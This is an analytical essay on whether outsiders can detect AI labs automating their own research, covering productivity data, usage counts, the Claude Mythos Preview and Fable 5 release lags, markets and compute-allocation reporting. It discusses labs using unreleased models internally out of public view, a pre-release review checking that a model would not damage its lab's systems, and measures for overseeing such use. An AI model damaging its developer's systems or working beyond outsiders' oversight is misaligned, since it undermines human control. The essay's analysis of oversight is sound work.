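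Large changes in industry-level productivity are also fairly common. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports that labour productivity in educational services grew by 11.3% in 2024. A significant part of this growth came from greater use of purchased services, so TFP is the better measure for comparing industries. But a jump in the software industry's TFP could still come from a popular new product or a change in the industry's price index.

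Industry accounts can show which industries a change in national productivity comes from. The bureau found that TFP contributed 0.3 percentage points a year more to private business growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19. Professional and technical services accounted for 0.2 points of that increase. If the labs made up 0.3% of GDP, doubling their productivity would add about as much in one year. But the 0.2 points are an annual average over five years for a very large industry, so they are stronger evidence than a similar change in a single year.

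More detailed productivity figures take longer to publish. The bureau published the 2024 results for 21 major industries in December 2025 and revised them three months later to include new employment and census data (*Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, 2026). The 2023 figures for 86 manufacturing industries did not come out until June 2026. The national TFP figure comes out sooner, but for the most recent year the bureau sorts capital into only six types, compared with 90 for earlier years, so software, research and films all fall under intellectual property.

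A finer breakdown also does not change how research is valued. Even if an industry were made up only of frontier labs, its productivity data would not show most of a doubling in the productivity of in-house research.

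## What do usage counts and product releases leave out?

Productivity data can reflect a better model only after customers have produced more with it. Usage counts change sooner because they record people and firms using AI whether or not they gain anything from it. AI companies and payment firms publish most of these counts, often within weeks of the period they cover. Their main limitation is that they cover only the use of products, so they miss models that only a lab's own staff can use.

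### What the main usage counts cover

The Anthropic Economic Index describes what people do with Claude. Anthropic samples anonymised transcripts and asks Claude standard questions about them, such as how complex the task was, how much the user left to Claude and whether Claude succeeded. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) draws on November 2025 transcripts from Claude.ai, the public website, and from Anthropic's own API, which developers use to build Claude into their products. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (Anthropic, 2026) also covers Cowork, an agent for office tasks.

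The index leaves out a good deal of ordinary commercial use. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* points out that Anthropic's own API is separate from access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A bank that moves its Claude use to Amazon's cloud drops out of the sample even if it uses Claude as before. Many of the results are also shares, which don't measure total use. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February, down from 24% in November. This share would have been the same if everyone had used Claude twice as much for the same tasks.

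Anthropic defines the sample by product, not by employer, so readers can't separate its staff's use from everyone else's. The March edition also could not include staff use of a far more capable model, because the sample ended on 12 February and staff got the model on 24 February. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports a separate study that Anthropic ran of its own workforce.

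OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* covered only the consumer plans of a product with about 700 million weekly users. It left out the business plans and the API, which companies usually use to put models to work. That is probably one reason only about 4% of the messages concerned programming. The data may include an OpenAI researcher's recipe request from a private account, but it almost certainly excludes that researcher's experiments. Outsiders can roughly infer these omissions from the list of plans covered.

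Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, counts a business as an AI user if it pays for AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share at 46.6% in December 2025, more than twice the rate from the Census Bureau's broader question. The share of businesses paying OpenAI was 36.8%, compared with 16.7% for Anthropic and 4.3% for Google, although Ramp thinks it misses many businesses that use Google's Gemini for free as part of their office software. Payment records are better evidence than survey respondents' memories, but Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who may be keener on new software than most firms.

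Ramp's figures don't include a lab's use of its own model, because the lab doesn't pay itself for that use. If Anthropic's researchers run a hundred Claude agents overnight, the run produces no invoice. A lab that used Ramp's cards and subscribed to a rival's chatbot would count as one more business using AI, however much research its own models did.

Some companies also publish the total number of tokens their models read and write. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Google said in July 2025 that it was processing 980 trillion tokens a month across its products and APIs, about twice as many as in May. That total might include in-house research, but Google gave only a single number. If research accounted for 1% of it, or about 10 trillion tokens, and Google's researchers then doubled their use, the total would rise by 1%. That increase would be hard to notice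 in a figure that had just doubled in two months. OpenAI has published separate figures for its own staff, which avoid this problem.

### Claude Mythos Preview before and after release

Outsiders usually can't tell how long a lab used a model before the model appeared in any of these counts. Claude Mythos Preview is an exception, because Anthropic has published most of the dates.

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own systems before giving staff an early version on 24 February 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that a data leak revealed the model's existence to the public in March.

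METR and Epoch AI tested the model before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, so they presumably did much of this work in March. Another outside test used an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best Claude model then on sale, rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the same four. The problem gave unusually quick and clear feedback, so it suited AI better than most research does. Still, the model could already do useful AI research when no customer could buy it.

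On 7 April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, for cybersecurity work only, through Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from everyone else because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Britain's AI Security Institute independently confirmed much of this. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

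Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of this class, to the general public on 9 June. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for vetted partners. On 12 June the US government put both under export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all of them. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

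| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff first used Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff get an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | About 50 partners have access | 42 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 108 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 127 |

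The release lag was therefore six weeks for the first partners and fifteen weeks for the public, or eighteen weeks until the public had lasting access. GPT-4's lag was about six months. The suspension also shows that usage counts may have little to do with capability. Customers' use of Fable 5 went from heavy to zero in a day, although the model was as capable as before.

These lags are less exact than the dates make them look. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early in-house one and a much stronger one that the partners received in April. Staff must have had the stronger version for less than six weeks. Fable 5 was a new model, and Anthropic's staff may have used it for some time before 9 June. The fifteen-week lag is therefore for a level of capability, not for a particular model. Mythos Preview never went on general release,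 so its own lag never ended.

General release did little to give the public access to some abilities. When a customer asks Fable 5 for help with hacking, a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At launch Anthropic added similar classifiers for work that could accelerate frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic says these classifiers are narrow and should not affect most AI research. But they cover work that matters a great deal in a frontier lab, so even after fifteen weeks the public could not use the full model to build its successors.

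Outside testing does not reliably capture what usage counts and product releases leave out. METR added its result for the early version of Mythos Preview to its public list on 8 May, ten weeks after Anthropic's staff began to use the model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against treating the list as a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes an estimate once a model is public, and sometimes lacks the capacity to test a notable release.

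### Results from models that nobody could buy

In an earlier example, OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and that it did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Outsiders knew about the result only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Their estimates of the typical lag can include only models that labs have released or talked about, so they would miss a model that a lab used for a year and then replaced without comment.

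In the most consequential case so far, Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected, and the companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

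Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December that urged a faster move to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but brought this forward to the first half of 2027. The government and both companies changed their plans because of models that had no customers.

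Outsiders cannot work out the release lag in this case because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have good reason to, since the details could help attackers. A lab may therefore have to hide a capability because of what makes it important. The statement is strong evidence that unreleased models can have effects outside a lab, but weaker evidence about AI research automation, because finding a flaw in a cipher is a different task from improving an AI model.

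Restricted models had already contributed to cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find two new attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affects systems in use.

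### Why a lab might keep its best model in-house

Safety and government orders explain the delays to the Claude models, but a lab may also hold a model back to get ahead of competitors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this incentive will grow. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their work could be worth more to the lab than the revenue from selling it. The lab with the best such model can use it to extend its lead, which the paper calls a "winner takes all" dynamic. Secrecy also helps the lab, because competitors learn less about a system they cannot use.

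Stix and colleagues therefore expect labs to scale back the release of their best systems, and think some may only ever be used internally. They acknowledge that very little is known about what labs use internally, so their argument is based more on incentives than on observed behaviour.

The record since April 2025 only partly supports the paper's prediction. Labs have kept releasing strong models, and Anthropic attributes its decision on Mythos Preview largely to the risk of cyberattacks. The classifiers that limit Fable 5's help with frontier AI development are closer to what the paper predicts. Anthropic says it is concerned that other developers might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, but the classifiers still leave competitors with less help from the model than Anthropic's own researchers get.

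There is also a good case that labs cannot hold back their models for long, because they need revenue and a model earns little while it stays in-house. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, which require them to convince investors that sales are growing fast. Fortune notes that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its listing. A company preparing to list has an obvious reason to release its best product, though the timing does not prove that this was Anthropic's motive.

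A lead over competitors also does not last. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It said it was working as quickly as it could towards a safe general release, but the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. It had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. A week later it released Fable 5. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that Anthropic went from limiting such a model to a handful of organisations to releasing a public version in less than three months.

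I find this fairly persuasive against the idea that a lab would withhold a much better general-purpose model for years. It is less persuasive about particular abilities, because a lab can now sell a model while restricting some of what it can do. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations can buy. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards, is available to everyone, and Anthropic earns money from both versions.

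Competition only forces a lab to match what its rivals sell. If a lab is two model generations ahead of its rivals' products, it can release the older of the two, keep up with the market and use the newer one for research. It would lose some sales, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the newer model speeds up the research.

### When does a lag of a few months matter?

A lag of a few months is unimportant for most questions about the economy. If a typical company takes five years to reorganise its work around a new model, waiting fifteen weeks for the model adds about 6% to the total time. Someone who wants to know whether AI has raised output per hour can ignore the lag.

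A constant lag also does not hide a change in the pace of progress for long. Suppose a lab always releases its models 3.5 months after its staff get them. If the lab doubled its pace, the models on sale would start to improve twice as fast 3.5 months later, and tests of those models would provide evidence of the change.

A growing lag is a much bigger problem. Suppose that, just as the faster progress is about to reach customers, the lag begins to grow by half a month every month. Each month, the models on sale then advance by only half a month of the lab's progress. At the doubled pace, that equals a month of progress at the old pace, so customers see models improve as fast as before. After a year, the lag is 9.5 months, and the lab's staff are using a model 19 months ahead of the one on sale, measured at the old pace. A steady series of public releases does not rule this out, though there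 is no evidence that any lab has done it, and the lost sales would be considerable.

A given lag also conceals more when progress is faster. Fifteen weeks conceal about 3.5 months of progress at the normal rate, 7 months at double that rate and nearly three years at ten times that rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's combined benchmark scores to compare Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with Mythos Preview, released in April. It estimates that the gain would normally have taken about six months, or more than eight by another calculation. If so, customers who could not get Mythos Preview that April were at least six months behind at the normal rate of progress, although only two months had passed since the previous release. However, the essay reads some of the scores off a chart and considers the jump a probable outlier. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos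 Preview, was back on the old trend.

Even a short lag matters when a model can have effects without customers, as it can in cryptography and AI research. A weakness in widely used cryptography is a problem from the day somebody finds it, even if the model that found it is never sold. Anthropic's staff had fifteen weeks to use the new model for AI research before the public got a comparable one, and no usage count recorded what they did.

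## Can markets and investment figures reveal the change indirectly?

A lab that uses a model internally for months before selling it to customers still needs chips, electricity and staff. It has to buy or rent the chips, and it raises much of the money from investors, who have good reason to find out how it is spent. Automated research might therefore show up in financial data even when surveys and usage counts miss it. But we could identify it there only if it affected spending or prices differently from growing customer demand and investor enthusiasm.

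### Capital spending on data centres

If AI agents can do useful research, a lab can turn extra computing into extra research, so it should want more data centres. Companies are building them. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. By Bloomberg's count, these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, although this includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

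Most of this spending would make sense without any automated research, because the same data centres serve customers. Suppose a lab doubled its research computing from $10 billion to $20 billion a year, and its suppliers spent the extra $10 billion on new capacity. That extra spending would be about 3% of the increase in the four companies' spending between 2025 and 2026. Companies also plan data centres well before they open, so the spending reflects executives' earlier expectations, which may have been wrong.

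### Todd's review of early 2026

In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined whether Claude Mythos Preview was a sign that the labs had already begun to speed themselves up. Todd looked at benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing.

Todd considers benchmarks the clearest signal, but the results were mixed. An outside estimate on Epoch AI's index, which combines 37 benchmarks, put Mythos Preview on the existing trend, while Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd gave more weight to Anthropic's index because he thought it contained more coding and agent tasks, which matter more for AI research. However, a commenter pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's data, so the two measurements were not independent.

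Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating. He also considered whether the model had learned general planning skills, or whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

Todd's productivity estimates counted against this last explanation. Anthropic's staff credited Opus 4.6, the model they had before Mythos Preview, with doubling their productivity, and Mythos Preview with a fourfold gain. Todd was sceptical of such self-reports and preferred an estimate of about 1.6 times. He calculated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace.

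Revenue is Todd's favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can speed up like this without any company growing faster. Todd noticed that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the overall rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total does. For example, if one company earns $3 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year while another earns $1 billion and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 5.1-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second.

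Annualised rates also exaggerate short bursts of growth. Todd's annualised figure for Anthropic in the first quarter is 81 times, which means that revenue tripled in three months (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that annual revenue rose from $9 billion to just over $25 billion, or about 2.8 times, which annualises to only about 60 times.

Todd argues that as AI improves, the price of computing should approach the value of the work that AI can do with it. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each did work worth $50 an hour, roughly an American office worker's wage, the chip would produce $500 of work an hour, so its rent could rise many times over. The price of computing had historically fallen about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months before the review.

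Todd saw signs of an acceleration driven by Anthropic but concluded that it was too early to tell. He wanted to see whether the next models were also above trend, whether Anthropic's revenue kept up its pace, and whether chip rents kept rising.

### Revenue and chip rents since the spring

Chip rents kept rising, but customers' spending on AI slowed. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used far more AI, but the price cuts held back their spending. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says the businesses that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest because a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of their work.

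The slowdown is therefore weak evidence against fast progress in the labs. If customers use three times as many tokens at 30% of the old price, revenue falls by 10%, even though they get much more out of AI.

Chip rents could respond earlier, because agents that run experiments overnight need chips just as customers' agents do. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the rent of Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, on an index compiled by the firm Ornn. Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives Ornn's figure in early December as $8.92, up from $6.38 three months before. SemiAnalysis's figure for the same chip rose less, from $5.52 to $6.62.

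Customer demand seems to be the main reason for the rise in chip rents. SemiAnalysis attributed the spring shortage to demand for Claude and open models, and to the money that labs had raised. Tunguz found that jumps in B200 rents lined up with public releases of new models. If in-house research were driving rents, at least some of the increase should have come earlier, when staff first got the models. This evidence is not decisive, because a lab that owns its chips or rents them on long contracts can move them between uses without affecting the rental market.

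There are also signs of spare capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has returned chips, that SpaceX has cut its rents, and that curbs on Chinese companies' access are freeing up more capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some AI startups rented too much capacity. Anthropic's decision to return chips counts slightly against the idea that automated research can absorb any amount of computing, but the company may have found cheaper or more suitable chips elsewhere.

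### Hiring, pay and published papers

Automation could raise or lower AI researchers' pay. While people still choose the experiments, a good researcher who directs a hundred agents is worth more to a lab than one who works alone, so pay should rise. Once the agents also choose the experiments well, the lab needs fewer researchers, and pay could fall. Hiring could also rise and then fall.

Competition between rich companies also raises pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. AI did much less of the labs' research then than it does now. A fall in hiring would be ambiguous too, since a lab that runs short of money also stops recruiting.

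A drop in publication has occasionally revealed secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. The inference was good because physicists had published freely until shortly before. AI labs, however, have had commercial reasons for secrecy for years. In March 2023, when AI could still do very little AI research, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. A further fall in publication would therefore be hard to interpret. So far, automation has not stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from publishing figures on how much their agents do.

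### What interest rates would show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. This signal does not depend on what labs buy or disclose. The paper considers both AI that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction.

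People who expect either to be much richer in the future or to be dead have less reason to save now, so they save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise both the future profits of companies and the interest rate at which investors discount those profits.

Economists usually express the link between growth and interest with the Ramsey rule. With a term for extinction, it is approximately

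r = ρ + γg + x,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and x is the annual probability of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and x is negligible, the interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the interest rate rises to 31%.

Chow and colleagues support the argument with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. Surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries gave similar results. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

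A third possibility is that investors give transformative AI a modest chance. The table uses the same numbers as above, with a possible jump in growth to 30% in 20 years.

| Probability that investors give to the jump | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of transformative AI hardly changes a bond's yield. Even if the bond would be worth nothing to its owner in that future, its price falls by at most 10%, which raises the yield by about a third of a percentage point a year over 30 years. Bond yields can therefore reveal a widespread, confident belief in transformative AI, but not a serious minority view.

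Halperin draws a similarly limited conclusion in the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March. The 30-year real interest rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thinks this shows that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth in the near future, but that growth of 5% would be hard to detect.

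Real rates have stayed high since then. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed in September that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February was in real rates. But Halperin attributes much of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy, and says that technology companies' borrowing is probably also pushing rates up. Meta alone issued a bond of about $27 billion. Borrowing to build data centres would raise rates even if investors were completely wrong about AI.

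The main objection to the argument is that transformative AI could lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by economist Caleb Maresca. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The model allows for unequal gains. If the gains go mainly to people who own shares in AI companies, a worker who expects to lose a job may save more and will want safe bonds, however fast the economy grows.

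Some evidence suggests that interest rates fall on good news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

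Investors seem to react to progress in AI, but it is unclear what they infer from it. In a simple model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made an extreme outcome such as extinction less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider unequal gains, as in Maresca's model. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, likewise doubt that lower yields mean lower growth expectations. Andrews and Farboodi summarise their explanation as good news about AI improving the government's finances and making its debt safer. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. As long as economists disagree about whether automated research would raise or lower interest rates, neither a rise nor a fall is good evidence that research has been automated.

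Bond yields began to move before the model releases, possibly because some outsiders had early access, but traders cannot react to a model they don't know about.

### Why the signals separate poorly

The table compares what each signal would probably do under the three explanations.

| Signal | Labs automate research | Customers want more AI | Investors become more enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
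| Capital spending | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Chip rents | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Labs' revenue | Rises after release | Rises | Changes little |
| Researchers' pay | Rises, may fall later | Rises | Rises |
| Published research | May fall | May fall as competition grows | May fall as competition grows |
| Real interest rates | Unclear | May rise through borrowing | May rise through borrowing |

Several signals that move together may have a single cause. If investors give the labs more money, the labs rent more chips, bid for more researchers and sign contracts for more data centres. Treating these as separate pieces of evidence for automated research would count the same investment several times.

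Comparing signals works somewhat better. Phillips notes that AI shares fell sharply in 2026 while chip rents rose, so stock market enthusiasm is a poor explanation for the higher rents. The surge in customers' use of AI explains them well. If rents kept rising after customers' use had levelled off, in-house research would become a more likely explanation, although the labs might also be training larger models.

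The best comparison is probably between a lab's research computing and its research staff. A lab with more customers or more money would normally expand both. If its research computing grew several times over while the number of researchers stayed the same, and its models improved faster than before, automation would be a strong candidate explanation. But market data do not show how much of a lab's computing goes to research.

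## What would a lab's allocation of computing power reveal?

A lab has to know where its computing power goes, because computing is one of its largest costs. It uses its chips in four main ways. Final training runs produce the models it releases. Experiments come before a final run and test which ideas work, mostly in smaller runs, some of which produce models that never leave the lab. Serving customers means running a finished model each time someone sends a request. Internal inference means running models for the lab's own staff and research.

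Automated research should raise a lab's internal inference, because agents need chips for the thinking that researchers do in their heads. When an agent reads through a log, finds a bug and plans the next test, a model has to process the log and generate every step of the plan. A hundred agents working overnight need roughly a hundred times as much computing for this as one agent does. Experiments also need chips, whether agents or people launch them.

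Outsiders know a fair amount about total spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget. These totals don't show how much computing power goes to running research agents rather than answering customers' questions.

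Chip counts have the same problem, since a lab can use the same chip for customers by day and for agents by night. For a lab inside a larger company, even its total computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI's first guess is that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab each use about half of their parent company's computing power.

### Two labs with the same public figures

Suppose labs A and B each have 100 units of computing power and the same sales, but lab A uses 5 units for internal inference and lab B uses 30.

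| | Lab A | Lab B | Can outsiders find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10 | 10 | Roughly, from the released models |
| Experiments | 50 | 25 | Rarely |
| Internal inference | 5 | 30 | Rarely |
| All research computing | 65 | 65 | Sometimes, from company filings |
| Serving customers | 35 | 35 | Sometimes, from company filings |
| Total computing | 100 | 100 | Often |
| Sales | 150 | 150 | Often |
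| Pay of research staff | 20 | 20 | Sometimes |

Every figure that outsiders are likely to get is the same for both labs. Their filings would show the same revenue, cost of serving customers and research budget, although lab B runs six times as much AI for its own work.

Lab B is not necessarily making faster progress, because it has half as much computing left for experiments. Its agents have to make each experiment about twice as useful just to keep up with lab A. If they do much better than that, lab B's models will eventually improve faster, which outsiders can measure, but its spending will still look like lab A's.

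Lab A could also be the more automated of the two. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects how a leading company would divide its computing once AI does most of its research. Running the AI researchers would take only 5–10% of the total, while their experiments would take 35% and generating training data 20%. These figures are a forecast, but it seems plausible that thinking about an experiment would often take less computing than running it. A small share of computing for internal inference is therefore weak evidence against automation.

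The absolute amount matters as well as the share. If OpenAI had spent 5% of its computing budget on internal inference in both 2025 and 2026, that spending would have grown from about $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion. Agents could do several times as much research while the share stayed the same.

### Measuring the distribution of computing

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed two measures based on this kind of data. One is how a lab divides its computing power among its activities. Their list of activities is more detailed than the four uses above, because it splits training into three stages and counts evaluation separately.

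A shift towards internal inference would suggest more automation, especially if internal inference grew faster than the computing used to serve customers. A growing company tends to run more of everything, so if both kinds of use double, the lab may simply have become larger. Automation is a better explanation if internal inference triples while customer use rises by half. But the ratio of internal to customer use would also rise if customers left for a competitor, and it could fall if a lab moved chips to paying customers to please investors before a stock market listing.

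Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this measure as moderate to high. Labs probably already track their computing carefully to control costs, and large training runs need months of planning and reserved hardware. Sorting computing jobs into categories is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to label jobs sent to the computing cluster and another to label the logs of in-house agents.

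Some jobs would be hard to label even with a good classifier. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses much of its computing power to run the model while it attempts tasks. One lab might count all of this as training, while another might count part of it as inference. An agent that writes practice problems for the next model could count as either internal inference or data generation. Comparing a lab with its own past is therefore more reliable than comparing it with another lab, provided the lab keeps its definitions the same.

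Better efficiency can hide growth in automation. If a new model does the same work with half the computing power, a lab can run twice as many agents without using more computing power for internal inference. Internal inference's share of the total also depends on the unit of measurement. Chan and colleagues count the arithmetic operations that chips perform, whereas most published figures are in dollars. Suppose lab B's chips reach 30% of their maximum speed in training and experiments but only 10% in internal inference. Internal inference would then account for nearly half of the lab's research spending (30 of 65 units) but only about 22% of the operations.

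Labs have good reason to keep secret how they allocate computing power, because it would show competitors how much they have and how productively they use it. In 2024, many frontier companies stopped publishing even the amount used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Chan and colleagues therefore rate the measure as highly sensitive and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting.

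### Measuring the capital share of research spending

The second measure is the capital share of research spending, which is spending on computing as a percentage of all research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

A lab's total research spending includes labour, computing and other costs. If AI takes over work that people used to do, computing should make up a larger share of that total and pay a smaller one. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of reporting computing's share as high, since companies already record their research costs for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions could make the figures easier to compare. They rate the sensitivity of disclosing it as only moderate, because a single percentage reveals little about a lab's methods.

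However, the share can rise for several other reasons. The table starts from the lab in the earlier national accounts example, which spends $1 billion on research staff and $7 billion on computing. The table leaves out other costs.

| What happens | Staff, $ billion | Computing, $ billion | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 7 | 87.5% |
| AI replaces half the staff, and the savings go on computing | 0.5 | 7.5 | 93.8% |
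| The lab does larger training runs | 1 | 15 | 93.8% |
| Chip prices halve and the lab uses four times as many | 1 | 14 | 93.3% |
| Chip prices halve and the lab uses the same number | 1 | 3.5 | 77.8% |
| Chip prices double and the lab uses the same number | 1 | 14 | 93.3% |

Replacing half the staff leads to the same capital share as paying for larger training runs. Cheaper chips raise the share only if the lab buys enough extra chips to increase its total spending on them, which in this example means more than doubling the number it uses. More expensive chips can also raise the share if the lab can't easily do without them.

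Anthropic provides an example of the price effect. According to the investment research firm Sacra, the ratio of the company's revenue to its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. The company attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost more than its usual supply. To the extent that such computing goes to research, it raises the capital share even if people and AI divide the work as before.

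Automation can also lower the share for a while if it pushes up researchers' pay. If the pay bill doubled to $2 billion and computing still cost $7 billion, the share would fall from 87.5% to about 78%.

The capital share would not separate labs A and B either. Both spend 65 units on research computing and 20 on staff, so both have a share of 76%. The share is more useful when combined with data on how a lab divides its computing between uses. If the share rose and the extra computing went to training, larger training runs would be the obvious explanation. If the extra computing went to internal inference while the number of researchers stayed the same, automation would be much more likely.

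### How labs have divided their computing so far

The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, is that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI spreads its research computing costs over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. Assuming three years would triple it instead, bringing total research computing, including training, to $6 billion.

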